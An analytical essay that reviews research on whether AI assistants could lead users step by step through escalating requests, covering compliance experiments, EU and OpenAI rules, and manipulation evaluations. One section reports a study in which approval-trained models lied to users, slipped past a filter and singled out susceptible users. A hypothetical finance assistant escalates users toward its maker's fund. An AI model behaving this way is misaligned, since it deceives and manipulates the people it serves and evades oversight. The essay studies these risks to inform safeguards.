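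A German experiment published soon afterwards used a customer-service chatbot for a bank. Participants had to ask it whether their debit card would work in the United States. After answering, the chatbot asked some of them to rate the conversation from one to five stars, and then to fill in a questionnaire lasting five to seven minutes. The control group received only the questionnaire request. Among the 153 people in the analysis, the odds of agreeing to the questionnaire were about 2.5 times as high after the star rating. If half of the control group had agreed, for example, about 71% of the other group would have agreed.

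This is the most direct evidence for premise 4 among the foot-in-the-door studies, because participants knew they were dealing with software and the software made both requests. The carry-over occurred within a single conversation. The chat ended once people answered, so the researchers measured willingness to fill in a questionnaire, not whether anyone filled it in.

The true effect could also be much smaller, because the researchers excluded 22 people who had declined to give a star rating. If the two groups in the analysis were about the same size and those 22 would also have declined the questionnaire, counting them would lower the 71% to about 55%. The researchers had already dropped 97 of the 308 initial participants for failing at least one check, such as whether they had noticed how the chatbot behaved. This could also have biased the result.

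The same experiment varied how human the chatbot seemed. One version called itself Alex, asked people how they were and responded to their answers. The odds of agreeing to the questionnaire were about four times as high with this version as with the plain one. A few lines of small talk may therefore increase compliance more than the preparatory request did, although with so few participants neither estimate is precise.

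Foot-in-the-door with the chatbot did not work noticeably better when people had a stronger sense that someone was there. That seems to contradict the Second Life results, where it worked only for human-like avatars. But 153 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and a talking cube may put people off in ways a plain chat window does not. Guadagno had argued that foot-in-the-door should still work online because it relies on people's wish to be consistent, which doesn't require the requester to seem vividly present. The chatbot result fits this argument better than the Second Life result does.

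Neither the chatbot nor the robots resembled current AI systems. The chatbot ran on IBM's Watson Assistant, which recognised what users wanted and picked a suitable reply, and it made its requests at fixed points in the conversation. A current model could write the requests itself and respond to people's reasons for refusing. This might make the technique more effective but also make the second request look more like a sales pitch.

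### Whether people feel they owe a machine anything

Low-ball and door-in-the-face seem to depend partly on commitment to the person who asks. If people feel no obligation to a machine, both techniques should be weaker when a machine uses them.

People return favours to machines, at least within a few minutes. In an experiment by B. J. Fogg, which Büttner and colleagues describe, 76 people worked on a task with a computer agent that was either helpful or less helpful. Those with the helpful agent were more willing to spend time helping it create a colour palette. CITlab reports a similar result with a robot. After a five-minute trivia game, 60% of the people the robot had helped during the game did 15 minutes of boring tasks for it, compared with 33% of those it had not helped. Whether participants liked the robot made no difference.

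These participants may have felt obliged to the researchers rather than to the machine. They knew that a person would use the results of their dull work, and may have thought that helping the robot was part of the study. The same doubt applies to an obedience experiment in which people kept renaming computer files by hand when a small humanoid robot asked them to, even after they had indicated that they wanted to stop. A comparison group that receives the same requests from a human helps show how much the machine contributes. Sandoval and colleagues included a human comparison when they had people play bargaining games with a robot or a person. People preferred to cooperate with the human, but their tendency to return favours did not differ significantly between the two.

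A bribe from a robot can also make people help it less. In another of Sandoval's experiments, a robot playing rock-paper-scissors asked people for a small favour and paid some of them extra for it. When the robot later asked for help with a second task, those it had paid extra helped less. The researchers suggest that people may have thought the robot was malfunctioning. Payment for a first act also weakens foot-in-the-door between people, so the result may not be specific to robots.

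Büttner and colleagues tested door-in-the-face with a humanoid robot on a pedestrian street in Goslar, Germany. The robot asked passers-by to spend two hours a week for two years helping international students learn about German culture. If they declined, it asked them to help at a single two-hour event. A control group heard only the second request.

Of the 53 people who received the large request first, 13 accepted it, and 9 of the other 40 accepted the smaller one. Overall, 41.5% agreed to something, compared with 51% (25 of 49) in the control group. The difference has a margin of error of about 19 points, so the technique may have reduced agreement considerably or raised it a little. Among only the people who refused the large request, the rate was 22.5%. Büttner and colleagues rightly don't rely on comparing that figure with the control group's 51%, because doing so removes the most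 willing quarter of one group and nobody from the other, which makes any backlash look stronger.

Surprisingly, 13 people agreed to two years of weekly help, whereas between 0% and 8% accepted the large request in the original human experiments and the Cologne replication. People may not take a promise to a robot seriously, in which case they have no reason to feel guilty about refusing or grateful for a concession. The robot also asked only whether they could imagine helping "in principle", which is easy to agree to, and they had already agreed to stop and talk to a robot. The experiment can't show which of these factors mattered because no human made the same requests in the same street.

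The low-ball has had more success. In *Evaluating Compliance-Without-Pressure Techniques for Increasing Participation in Online Communities*, Masli and Terveen tested it alongside foot-in-the-door on Cyclopath, a map that its users edit together. Both techniques increased contributions, but users did more work under the low-ball. The result is useful because contributing is a real behaviour and no one was physically present with the users when the terms changed. They may still have felt committed to the community that runs the map, or to the task they had accepted.

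### Weeks and months of contact

A single conversation with an AI model can have a lasting effect. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had GPT-4 Turbo argue against it over three rounds of messages. Across experiments with 2,190 people, belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not shrunk two months later. In Hackenburg and colleagues' research, the effects on political opinions faded, with well under half remaining after a month.

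Both studies are evidence of persistence. They don't show compounding, because nobody measured what a second conversation would have added. They also don't show carry-over, because the model made no preparatory request.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence on it and less contact with other people. Voice users at first seemed less lonely and less dependent than text users, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

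People chose how much to use the chatbot beyond what the study required, and lonely people may have talked to it more. The link with daily use therefore doesn't establish that each conversation made people a little more dependent. Dependence still matters to the argument from small steps, because people who rely on a system may be more likely to do what it asks. The study didn't test that, because the chatbot made no requests.

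*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) comes closer to measuring influence that builds up. In one experiment, people briefly saw a group of faces and judged whether the group looked more happy or more sad on average. They had a slight bias, answering "sad" about 53% of the time. An AI system trained on these answers exaggerated the bias, answering "sad" about 65% of the time.

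New participants then made the same judgements. After each one, they saw the AI's answer and could change their own. As they saw more of the AI's answers, their own first answers moved towards them, from about 50% "sad" to about 56%. People who saw other people's answers did not develop such a bias. In a separate experiment, people saw pictures of financial managers produced by the image generator Stable Diffusion, most of which showed white men. This made them more likely to choose a white man as a probable financial manager.

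The face experiment shows that an AI system can influence judgements it isn't present for, since participants gave their first answer before seeing the AI's. It is also the best evidence of accumulation among the studies of machines, because it shows that the shift can grow with repetition. Practice or fatigue can't explain the growth, since a group that saw human answers for the same number of rounds did not shift.

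There are two reasons not to treat this study as proof of premise 2. First, the participants were learning to match a source that kept making the same error, so their bias would probably stop growing once it reached the AI's. In the argument from small steps, each step takes people somewhat further than the last. Second, telling happy faces from sad ones requires no sacrifice and involves no principles, so people have little reason to resist. The loop in the title went round only once, from people to the AI and back to other people. If developers trained a new system on the second group's answers, the bias might grow again, but across a population rather than in one person who receives a series of requests.

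The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues is still the most direct test of repeated persuasion over weeks, but its participants had too few relevant conversations to show the effect of ten or twenty.

Studies with robots have not filled this gap. *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025) tested a robot that encouraged people to sit less. Meeting the robot again did not strengthen people's relationship with it. Those who felt more attached to it responded more to some of its strategies, but this is a correlation, and they may be more cooperative in general.

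In *Using Multiple Robots to Increase Suggestion Persuasiveness in Public Space*, Tae, Ogawa and colleagues (2021) recorded how many of 2,258 passers-by used hand sanitiser in a corridor at a Japanese university. On some days there was no robot, on others one robot gave three short reminders as people walked past, and on others three robots gave one reminder each. Use was lowest without robots and highest with three.

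People heard three reminders whether there was one robot or three, so the comparison shows an effect of adding speakers, not messages, and doesn't establish that small influences add up. Tae and colleagues also tested each arrangement for only three days, during a summer when Covid-19 infections in Japan were rising, so a few unusual days could have changed the result. A fourth arrangement, with one robot giving one reminder, would have shown whether the second and third reminders added anything.

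### How an AI assistant differs from a stranger at the door

The person who asked Palo Alto residents to put up a sign knew nothing about them and made one request. An AI assistant may have a record of everything a user has told it and agreed to, and could bring up an earlier agreement when the user hesitates over a larger request. If the effect depends on people remembering earlier requests, as Dolinski suggested, such a reminder should strengthen the effect, but it could equally make people notice that the assistant is keeping track. None of the experiments in this section compared a machine that had a memory of earlier requests with one that had none.

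An assistant can also adapt its next request to the user's last answer. Dolinski's experiment with students suggested that a second request works better after a few days if the person agreed to the first, and immediately if the person refused. Few people would keep to such a schedule, but software could follow it for every user. The Goslar robot adapted in a very simple way, making the smaller request only to people who had refused the large one, but this did not increase compliance.

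In three experiments with almost 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it well made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to what the model knew about a person mattered less. It is unknown whether tailoring matters more for requests, but knowing that someone is free on Saturdays probably helps more in getting them to volunteer than in changing their mind about taxes.

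An AI system can easily repeat a request to many people, which matters even if influence never compounds. Suppose a small first request raises agreement to a larger one from 2% to 3%. That would add one yes for a person who knocks on a hundred doors and 10,000 for a service with a million users. The service could also test many sequences of requests on its users and keep those that work, and a system trained on user approval might arrive at such a sequence without anyone designing it. But this would be a small influence on each of many people, whereas the argument from small steps claims that one person can be led a long way.

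Choosing the right moment might also help. Velez and colleagues had their chatbot wait for natural openings, which reduced the number of attempts. They did not compare it with a chatbot that raised the subject at random, so they can't tell whether the timing helped.

Other differences should make an assistant less influential than a person. People may feel less embarrassed about refusing a machine, and they won't run into it later. The favour experiments suggest that people still feel some obligation to a machine. Most of those experiments had no human requester for comparison, so it is harder to tell how much weaker that obligation is than between people.

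Repeated conversations might partly make up for this. In experiments by Guadagno and Cialdini, women were less persuaded by another woman's arguments by e-mail than in person, but the difference was smaller if the two had already met. Men were generally persuaded about equally by e-mail and in person. If the same holds for machines, an assistant's hundredth conversation with someone could be more persuasive than its first. The study of the sitting robot is slight evidence against this, since more contact did not bring people closer to the robot.

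People may also pay less attention to a machine. In an experiment described by CITlab, a computer agent asked people to do boring tasks. Attentive participants agreed only when it gave a proper reason, while inattentive ones agreed when it gave any reason after the word "because". Someone who approves an assistant's suggestions all day may be closer to the second group. Inattention could increase compliance more in a long sequence of requests than in a short one, because people who aren't thinking about each request are less likely to notice where the requests are heading.

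Users also start most conversations with an assistant and can end them at any time, whereas the householders in the classic experiments had to answer someone who had phoned them or come to their door. The bank chatbot researchers point out that customers often leave once they have their answer, before the chatbot can make a request. Their experiment couldn't measure this, because participants had agreed to stay until the end.

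## Judging an AI system one request at a time

Premise 5 is that a sequence can be manipulative even if every step passes a per-step test. This is partly a matter of logic. A property is *compositional* if a sequence has it whenever every step has it. "Contains no swear words" is compositional, but "takes less than an hour to read" is not, because twenty ten-minute messages take more than three hours.

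### Limits on steps and limits on sequences

Suppose a per-step test passes any message that raises the chance of granting the target request by less than 5 percentage points, and an assistant sends ten messages that each raise that chance by 4 points. If the shifts last and add up, the chance goes from 20% to 60%, although every message passed. Even if half of the accumulated shift faded before each new message, the total shift would reach almost 8 points. "Shifts the person by less than 5 points" is therefore not compositional, and lowering the threshold only increases the number of steps needed to exceed the limit.

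A budget works better. Let *p*₀ be the chance of agreement at the start and *p*ᵢ the chance after message *i*. The total shift is the sum of the separate shifts:

*p*ₙ − *p*₀ = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) + (*p*₂ − *p*₁) + … + (*p*ₙ − *p*ₙ₋₁)

If message *i* can raise the chance by at most *c*ᵢ, whatever came before it, then all *n* messages together can raise it by at most *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ. For example, ten messages with a limit of half a percentage point each can raise it by at most 5 percentage points.

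The guarantee fails if the limits hold only for messages tested alone. In the shoe shop example, the discount and the price correction, tested separately, might not make anyone more willing to pay the full price, so each would get a limit of zero. But together they form a low-ball, which raised compliance by about 20 points in the pooled experiments.

Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about people, has a budget of this kind. Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e raised to the power ε, where ε is the analysis's privacy loss. The losses add up, so two analyses with losses of 0.1 and 0.2 have a combined loss of at most 0.3. An organisation can set a limit on the total loss in advance and stop answering questions once it reaches that limit.

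In *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, Rogers and colleagues (2016) extended such budgets to analysts who choose each analysis after seeing earlier results, much as an assistant might choose its next request after reading the user's last answer. A *filter* stops the process before it exceeds the budget, and an *odometer* tracks the running total. With simple addition, both give the same bounds as the ordinary rule, according to *DDUO* (2021). But *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) notes that an odometer's reading is not the same as a limit promised in advance.

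A similar budget for influence would be hard to set. In differential privacy, the limit on each analysis follows from the random noise that the software adds, so it holds regardless of what the analyst already knows. Nobody can prove such a limit for a message. Experiments only estimate the average shift after the histories that researchers tested, and a few people may shift far more than the average. A budget would also treat all influence alike, so it might stop an AI running coach from encouraging a user before they could run 5 km.

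### A finance assistant and a running coach

Two hypothetical AI systems each have ten sessions with a user, a few weeks apart. One is a finance assistant whose user wanted help remembering bills, and the other is a running coach whose user wanted to train for a half-marathon.

| Session | Finance assistant asks to | Coach's longest run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send reminders when bills are due | 3 km |
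| 2 | See the account balance | 4 km |
| 3 | See every transaction | 5 km |
| 4 | Move up to £100 a month into savings, asking each time | 6 km |
| 5 | Move up to £130 a month without asking | 7.5 km |
| 6 | Invest up to £170 a month, asking each time | 9 km |
| 7 | Invest up to £220 a month without asking | 11.5 km |
| 8 | Raise the limit to £290 | 14 km |
| 9 | Raise the limit to £380 | 17.5 km |
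| 10 | Raise the limit to £500 | 21 km |

Each amount or distance is at most a third larger than the one before. The finance assistant states every amount correctly and does nothing until the user agrees. But it puts the money into a fund that its maker owns and that charges 2% a year, which the user could learn only from the fund's documents. After ten years at £500 a month, the user would have paid in £60,000, and the maker would be collecting about £1,200 a year even if the fund had not grown.

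Most people would object to the finance assistant but not to the coach, so gradually increasing requests is not manipulative in itself. A test based only on whether requests increase would flag both.

Now suppose another company's finance assistant sends the same messages, except that its first one adds, "We hope you will eventually invest £500 a month in our own fund, which charges 2% a year." Because the later messages are identical, a per-step test must treat the £500 request the same way for both assistants. It either allows the undisclosed sequence or blocks a request that the second assistant's user has known about from the start. The test is also unlikely to block the undisclosed sequence at its first message, which only offers bill reminders.

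This supports premise 5 for anyone who considers the undisclosed version manipulative, though someone might reply that it is just poor service. They might also object that a good per-step test would require the assistant to name the fund's owner and fees in session 6. That rule would improve the example, but users still wouldn't learn that the assistant meant to keep raising the limit. A test could also require each request to describe the earlier ones, but checking those descriptions for accuracy would require the history.

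### Criteria for a manipulative sequence

One difference between the examples is that the runner knew the final aim at the start. Disclosure of the aim is a useful criterion because the record can show whether it happened. But many harmless sequences start without a final aim. Someone who only wants to get fitter may enjoy running 5 km and then decide to try 10. A company can also disclose its aim somewhere nobody will read it. It would be more reasonable to expect an assistant to state an aim as soon as it has one, and to repeat it whenever it asks for more.

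Another possible criterion is whether the person would have accepted the outcome at the start. The question should be about the goal rather than doing it immediately, because a beginner who wants to run a half-marathon would still refuse to run 21 km on the first day. A company could ask a random sample of new users whether they would like to work towards investing £500 a month in its fund. Suppose 10% say yes, but 40% of all users who start the usual ten sessions end up investing that much. The service has then led many people to an outcome they would not have chosen at first.

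Some of that 30-point gap may be legitimate, because users who have watched the assistant handle £100 correctly for months have good reason to trust it with more. To separate trust from the effect of the steps, the company could give another random group the same months of good service and then ask for £500 in a single open request. Trust would explain most of the gap if 35% of that group agreed, while the steps would explain most of it if only 12% did.

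It also matters whether people can still leave easily. The runner can stop at any time and still be fitter than before. Selling the fund might take a phone call and three weeks, and the assistant might offer no way to return to an earlier limit. But an easy exit isn't enough, because in the low-ball experiments many people stayed with the worse deal even though they could back out without penalty.

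Who benefits from the sequence is the least decisive criterion. A shop assistant who recommends good shoes earns money from the sale without manipulating anyone. Tricking a friend into seeing a doctor is manipulative even though it serves the friend's interest. A conflict of interest is better treated as a reason to examine the sequence closely than as proof of manipulation.

The coach meets all four criteria and the finance assistant meets none. Most real sequences would meet only some. For example, a language app may openly aim at fluency but make its paid subscription hard to cancel. Testers could check disclosure and ease of leaving from the records, but they would need experiments to estimate what people would have accepted.

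### When the person's values change

Suppose the finance user starts out believing that people should always know where their money goes. By session 10, the user sincerely thinks it is better to leave such things to software, and would agree again after reading every message. At the start, they would have rejected the outcome even knowing all about the fund and its fees.

Judging the sequence by the person's original values would mean condemning some good changes, such as when a teacher changes what students care about or a runner who once hated exercise comes to love it. The person's later values are too lenient a standard, because the most effective manipulation would leave people pleased with the result.

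It seems better to look at how the change happened. A user who changed their mind after reading arguments on both sides is in a different position from one who never discussed the question and got used to saying yes. If self-perception theory is right, granting requests may itself change how people see themselves, without giving them any reason for the new view.

One test is to tell people how the change came about and see whether they still approve. The runner would probably not mind learning that the coach raised the distances gradually, since that is how training works. The finance user might mind learning that the assistant asked for a little more each time because this brought in more money. The test can fail if someone's values have changed so much that they approve anyway.

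The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, addresses a similar problem. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the October 2026 version that warns against both optimising for immediate approval and privately deciding what someone "really" wants. The model may help users reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. An assistant that followed this guidance could not justify the ten sessions by predicting that the user would be glad in the end.

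The Spec also has an example of an earlier wish conflicting with a later one, described in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing the new version with the previous one. A user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. Ordering it straight away would ignore the earlier wish, and flatly refusing would give that wish too much weight. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait. Asking works well for impulses but helps less when someone's values have gradually changed, because the person answering already has the new values.

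### Sequences that nobody planned

A company can end up with a manipulative sequence without designing one. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models to earn approval from users played by other language models. The training rewarded the equivalent of a thumbs-up and penalised the equivalent of a thumbs-down, but nobody told the models to manipulate.

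In one setting, users wanted to book a trip, but the booking software always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say it had made the booking. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies, but the model learned a tactic the filter missed, which was to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

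Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful advice, the model learned to give it to them while behaving well with everyone else. It identified them from clues in their background, such as signs that they were easily convinced. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, and further safety training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

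The experiment used simulated users and conversations of only one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps, harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, which they attributed to unstable training. So the experiment shows that training on approval can produce manipulation without a plan, but not that it produces long sequences of manipulation.

A long sequence could still arise. Suppose finance users approve of increases of up to a third and dislike larger ones. Training on approval alone would not encourage the assistant to ask for more money. But if the training also rewarded the amount invested, the best request in each session would be the largest one the user still approved of. Over several sessions, this would produce the rising limits in the table, even though the system never represents £500 as a goal. No one could then disclose the final amount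 at the start, and the company would have to discover the pattern by testing.

Approval has since become a more practical concern. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had become too flattering, and said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models for signs that the AI undermined people's judgement about beliefs, values or actions, and found that the potential for this appeared to be increasing. Neither case shows a model leading people step by step.

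### What the EU's ban covers

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans a manipulative AI system only if it meets several conditions. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Significant harm must also be reasonably likely, as Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

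The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission adopted guidelines on how it interprets the prohibitions. Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory describes these guidelines as non-binding.

The ban concerns techniques and their effects on decisions, so it isn't limited to single messages. The Act's introductory recitals also mention harms "that may be accumulated over time", in a passage on exploiting vulnerabilities. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban on manipulative techniques applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, so the word "purposefully" may not exclude a sequence that emerged from training. *Red Lines* also describes the threshold as high and partly subjective.

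It is unclear whether the finance assistant would reach that threshold. Its maker could argue that the user approved every step and that the fund's documents disclosed the fees. A regulator could answer that the user never had a chance to consider the whole plan. They would probably also disagree about whether £1,200 a year in fees is significant harm. The regulator would need the record of all ten sessions, because in the tenth request the user only agrees to raise a limit.

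### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec has long had a rule against manipulation. The OpenAI (2025) version says the company will not allow anyone to use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that these "red lines" did not change in October 2026.

The new version adds guidance on using context, including memories of past conversations. The model should carry over preferences and corrections so that users don't have to repeat themselves, and distinguish what they said from what it inferred. It should also help people understand, choose and act for themselves. If someone asks for work that conflicts with a skill they want to learn, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let them choose between having it done and working on it together. It needs explicit, specific permission for actions that would burden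 users with much more than their request implied.

These rules have the model consider earlier messages, but mostly to work out what the user wants. A rule on gradual influence would also have the model check how far its own earlier suggestions had moved the user. The finance assistant has explicit permission for every increase, so the rule on side effects would not stop it.

Models also sometimes lack the necessary history. The 2025 Spec notes that ChatGPT shortens very long conversations, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and that users may not know which parts the model can still access. If the original limit is no longer available, the assistant can't tell that the current one is five times as high. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec.

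### Evaluations of manipulation

Google reported manipulation tests for its Gemini 3 Pro model in 2025, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) extends them. Participants in the United States, Britain and India talked to an AI model about public policy, finance or health. The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and behaviour changed. Some of the decisions had real stakes. Measuring these changes is much better than judging messages by their wording, because a harmless-looking conversation could still change what people do. But comparing topics and countries can't show how much a tenth session would add to the effect of the first nine.

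*CogManip* (2026) tests 13 models in multi-turn conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4o plays the user, and another copy judges the result. This makes long conversations cheap to run, but GPT-4o may not respond to pressure as people do, and the judge may overlook the same tactics as the simulated user.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, also used simulated users, in 48,540 conversations with ten models. The models behaved desirably in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. They did worst at supporting users' learning and skills, avoiding undesirable behaviour in 16.3% of evaluations. An assistant that does everything for people could make them more dependent without asking them for anything, which is a different risk from a series of requests.

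| Rule or test | What it can take into account |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | All the sessions, if a regulator has the records |
| OpenAI Model Spec, October 2026 | Earlier sessions, where the model remembers them |
| *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* | Interactions with a person and that person's later decisions |
| *CogManip* | A simulated conversation of several turns |
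| ImpactBench | A simulated conversation of several turns |
| Anthropic's study of Claude | Real conversations, rather than a user's whole history |

All of these tests look beyond single messages. They are weaker on sequences spread over weeks, because each conversation might pass on its own even if the whole sequence would not, the same flaw that comes from testing one message at a time.

A direct test would run all ten sessions with the same simulated or volunteer user and record what the user had agreed to by the end. The running coach's sessions could serve as a harmless comparison.

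### Are the effects too weak to matter?

The average effects in the experiments are modest, and eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot hardly changed political views. These results are a good reason to doubt that AI systems can lead most people to believe or do anything. But checking each request separately still can't show that small influences don't add up, because those checks can't detect a cumulative effect.

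The average effect can also be small when the effect on a few people is large. If a sequence of requests raises agreement from 20% to 70% among the most susceptible 2% of users and has no effect on anyone else, average agreement rises from 20% to 21%. An experiment would need about 25,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. Researchers who knew in advance which users were susceptible could detect the effect with a few dozen of them.

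If the finance assistant led 1% of a million users to invest £500 a month, its maker's fund would receive £60 million a year. How much monitoring that justifies depends on the harm. A slightly expensive fund matters less than a sequence that ends with someone borrowing money to invest or stopping their medication.

### Privacy and false alarms

Checking whole histories means keeping them and letting a person or a program read them. People tell assistants about their health, debts and relationships, so a complete record could do more harm if the wrong people got it than the manipulation it was meant to catch.

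A monitor for manipulative sequences would also produce many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 out of a million users experience such a sequence, and the monitor catches 90% of these cases while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 real cases and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be right. Many of the false alarms would involve ordinary help, since learning a language, recovering from an injury and paying off a debt all happen in steps.

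These are strong objections to reading everyone's conversations, but developers have other options. Before release, they can test long sequences of requests with simulated users and paid volunteers. Once a system is in use, they can track a few consequential facts instead of the text, such as how much money the assistant can move and whether it still has to ask for permission. This would resemble a privacy odometer, but it would count permissions, which software can measure exactly, rather than shifts in willingness.

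An assistant could also show the user the history. Before raising the limit to £500, the finance assistant could say that it started with bill reminders, that the limit has gone up five times since it began moving money, and that all new investments go into its maker's fund. It could then offer the earlier limits instead. Nobody else would need to see the record, and the runner would lose nothing by reading a similar message about distances. But people who have agreed nine times might confirm the summary out of habit, so developers would need to test whether the summary changes their decisions.
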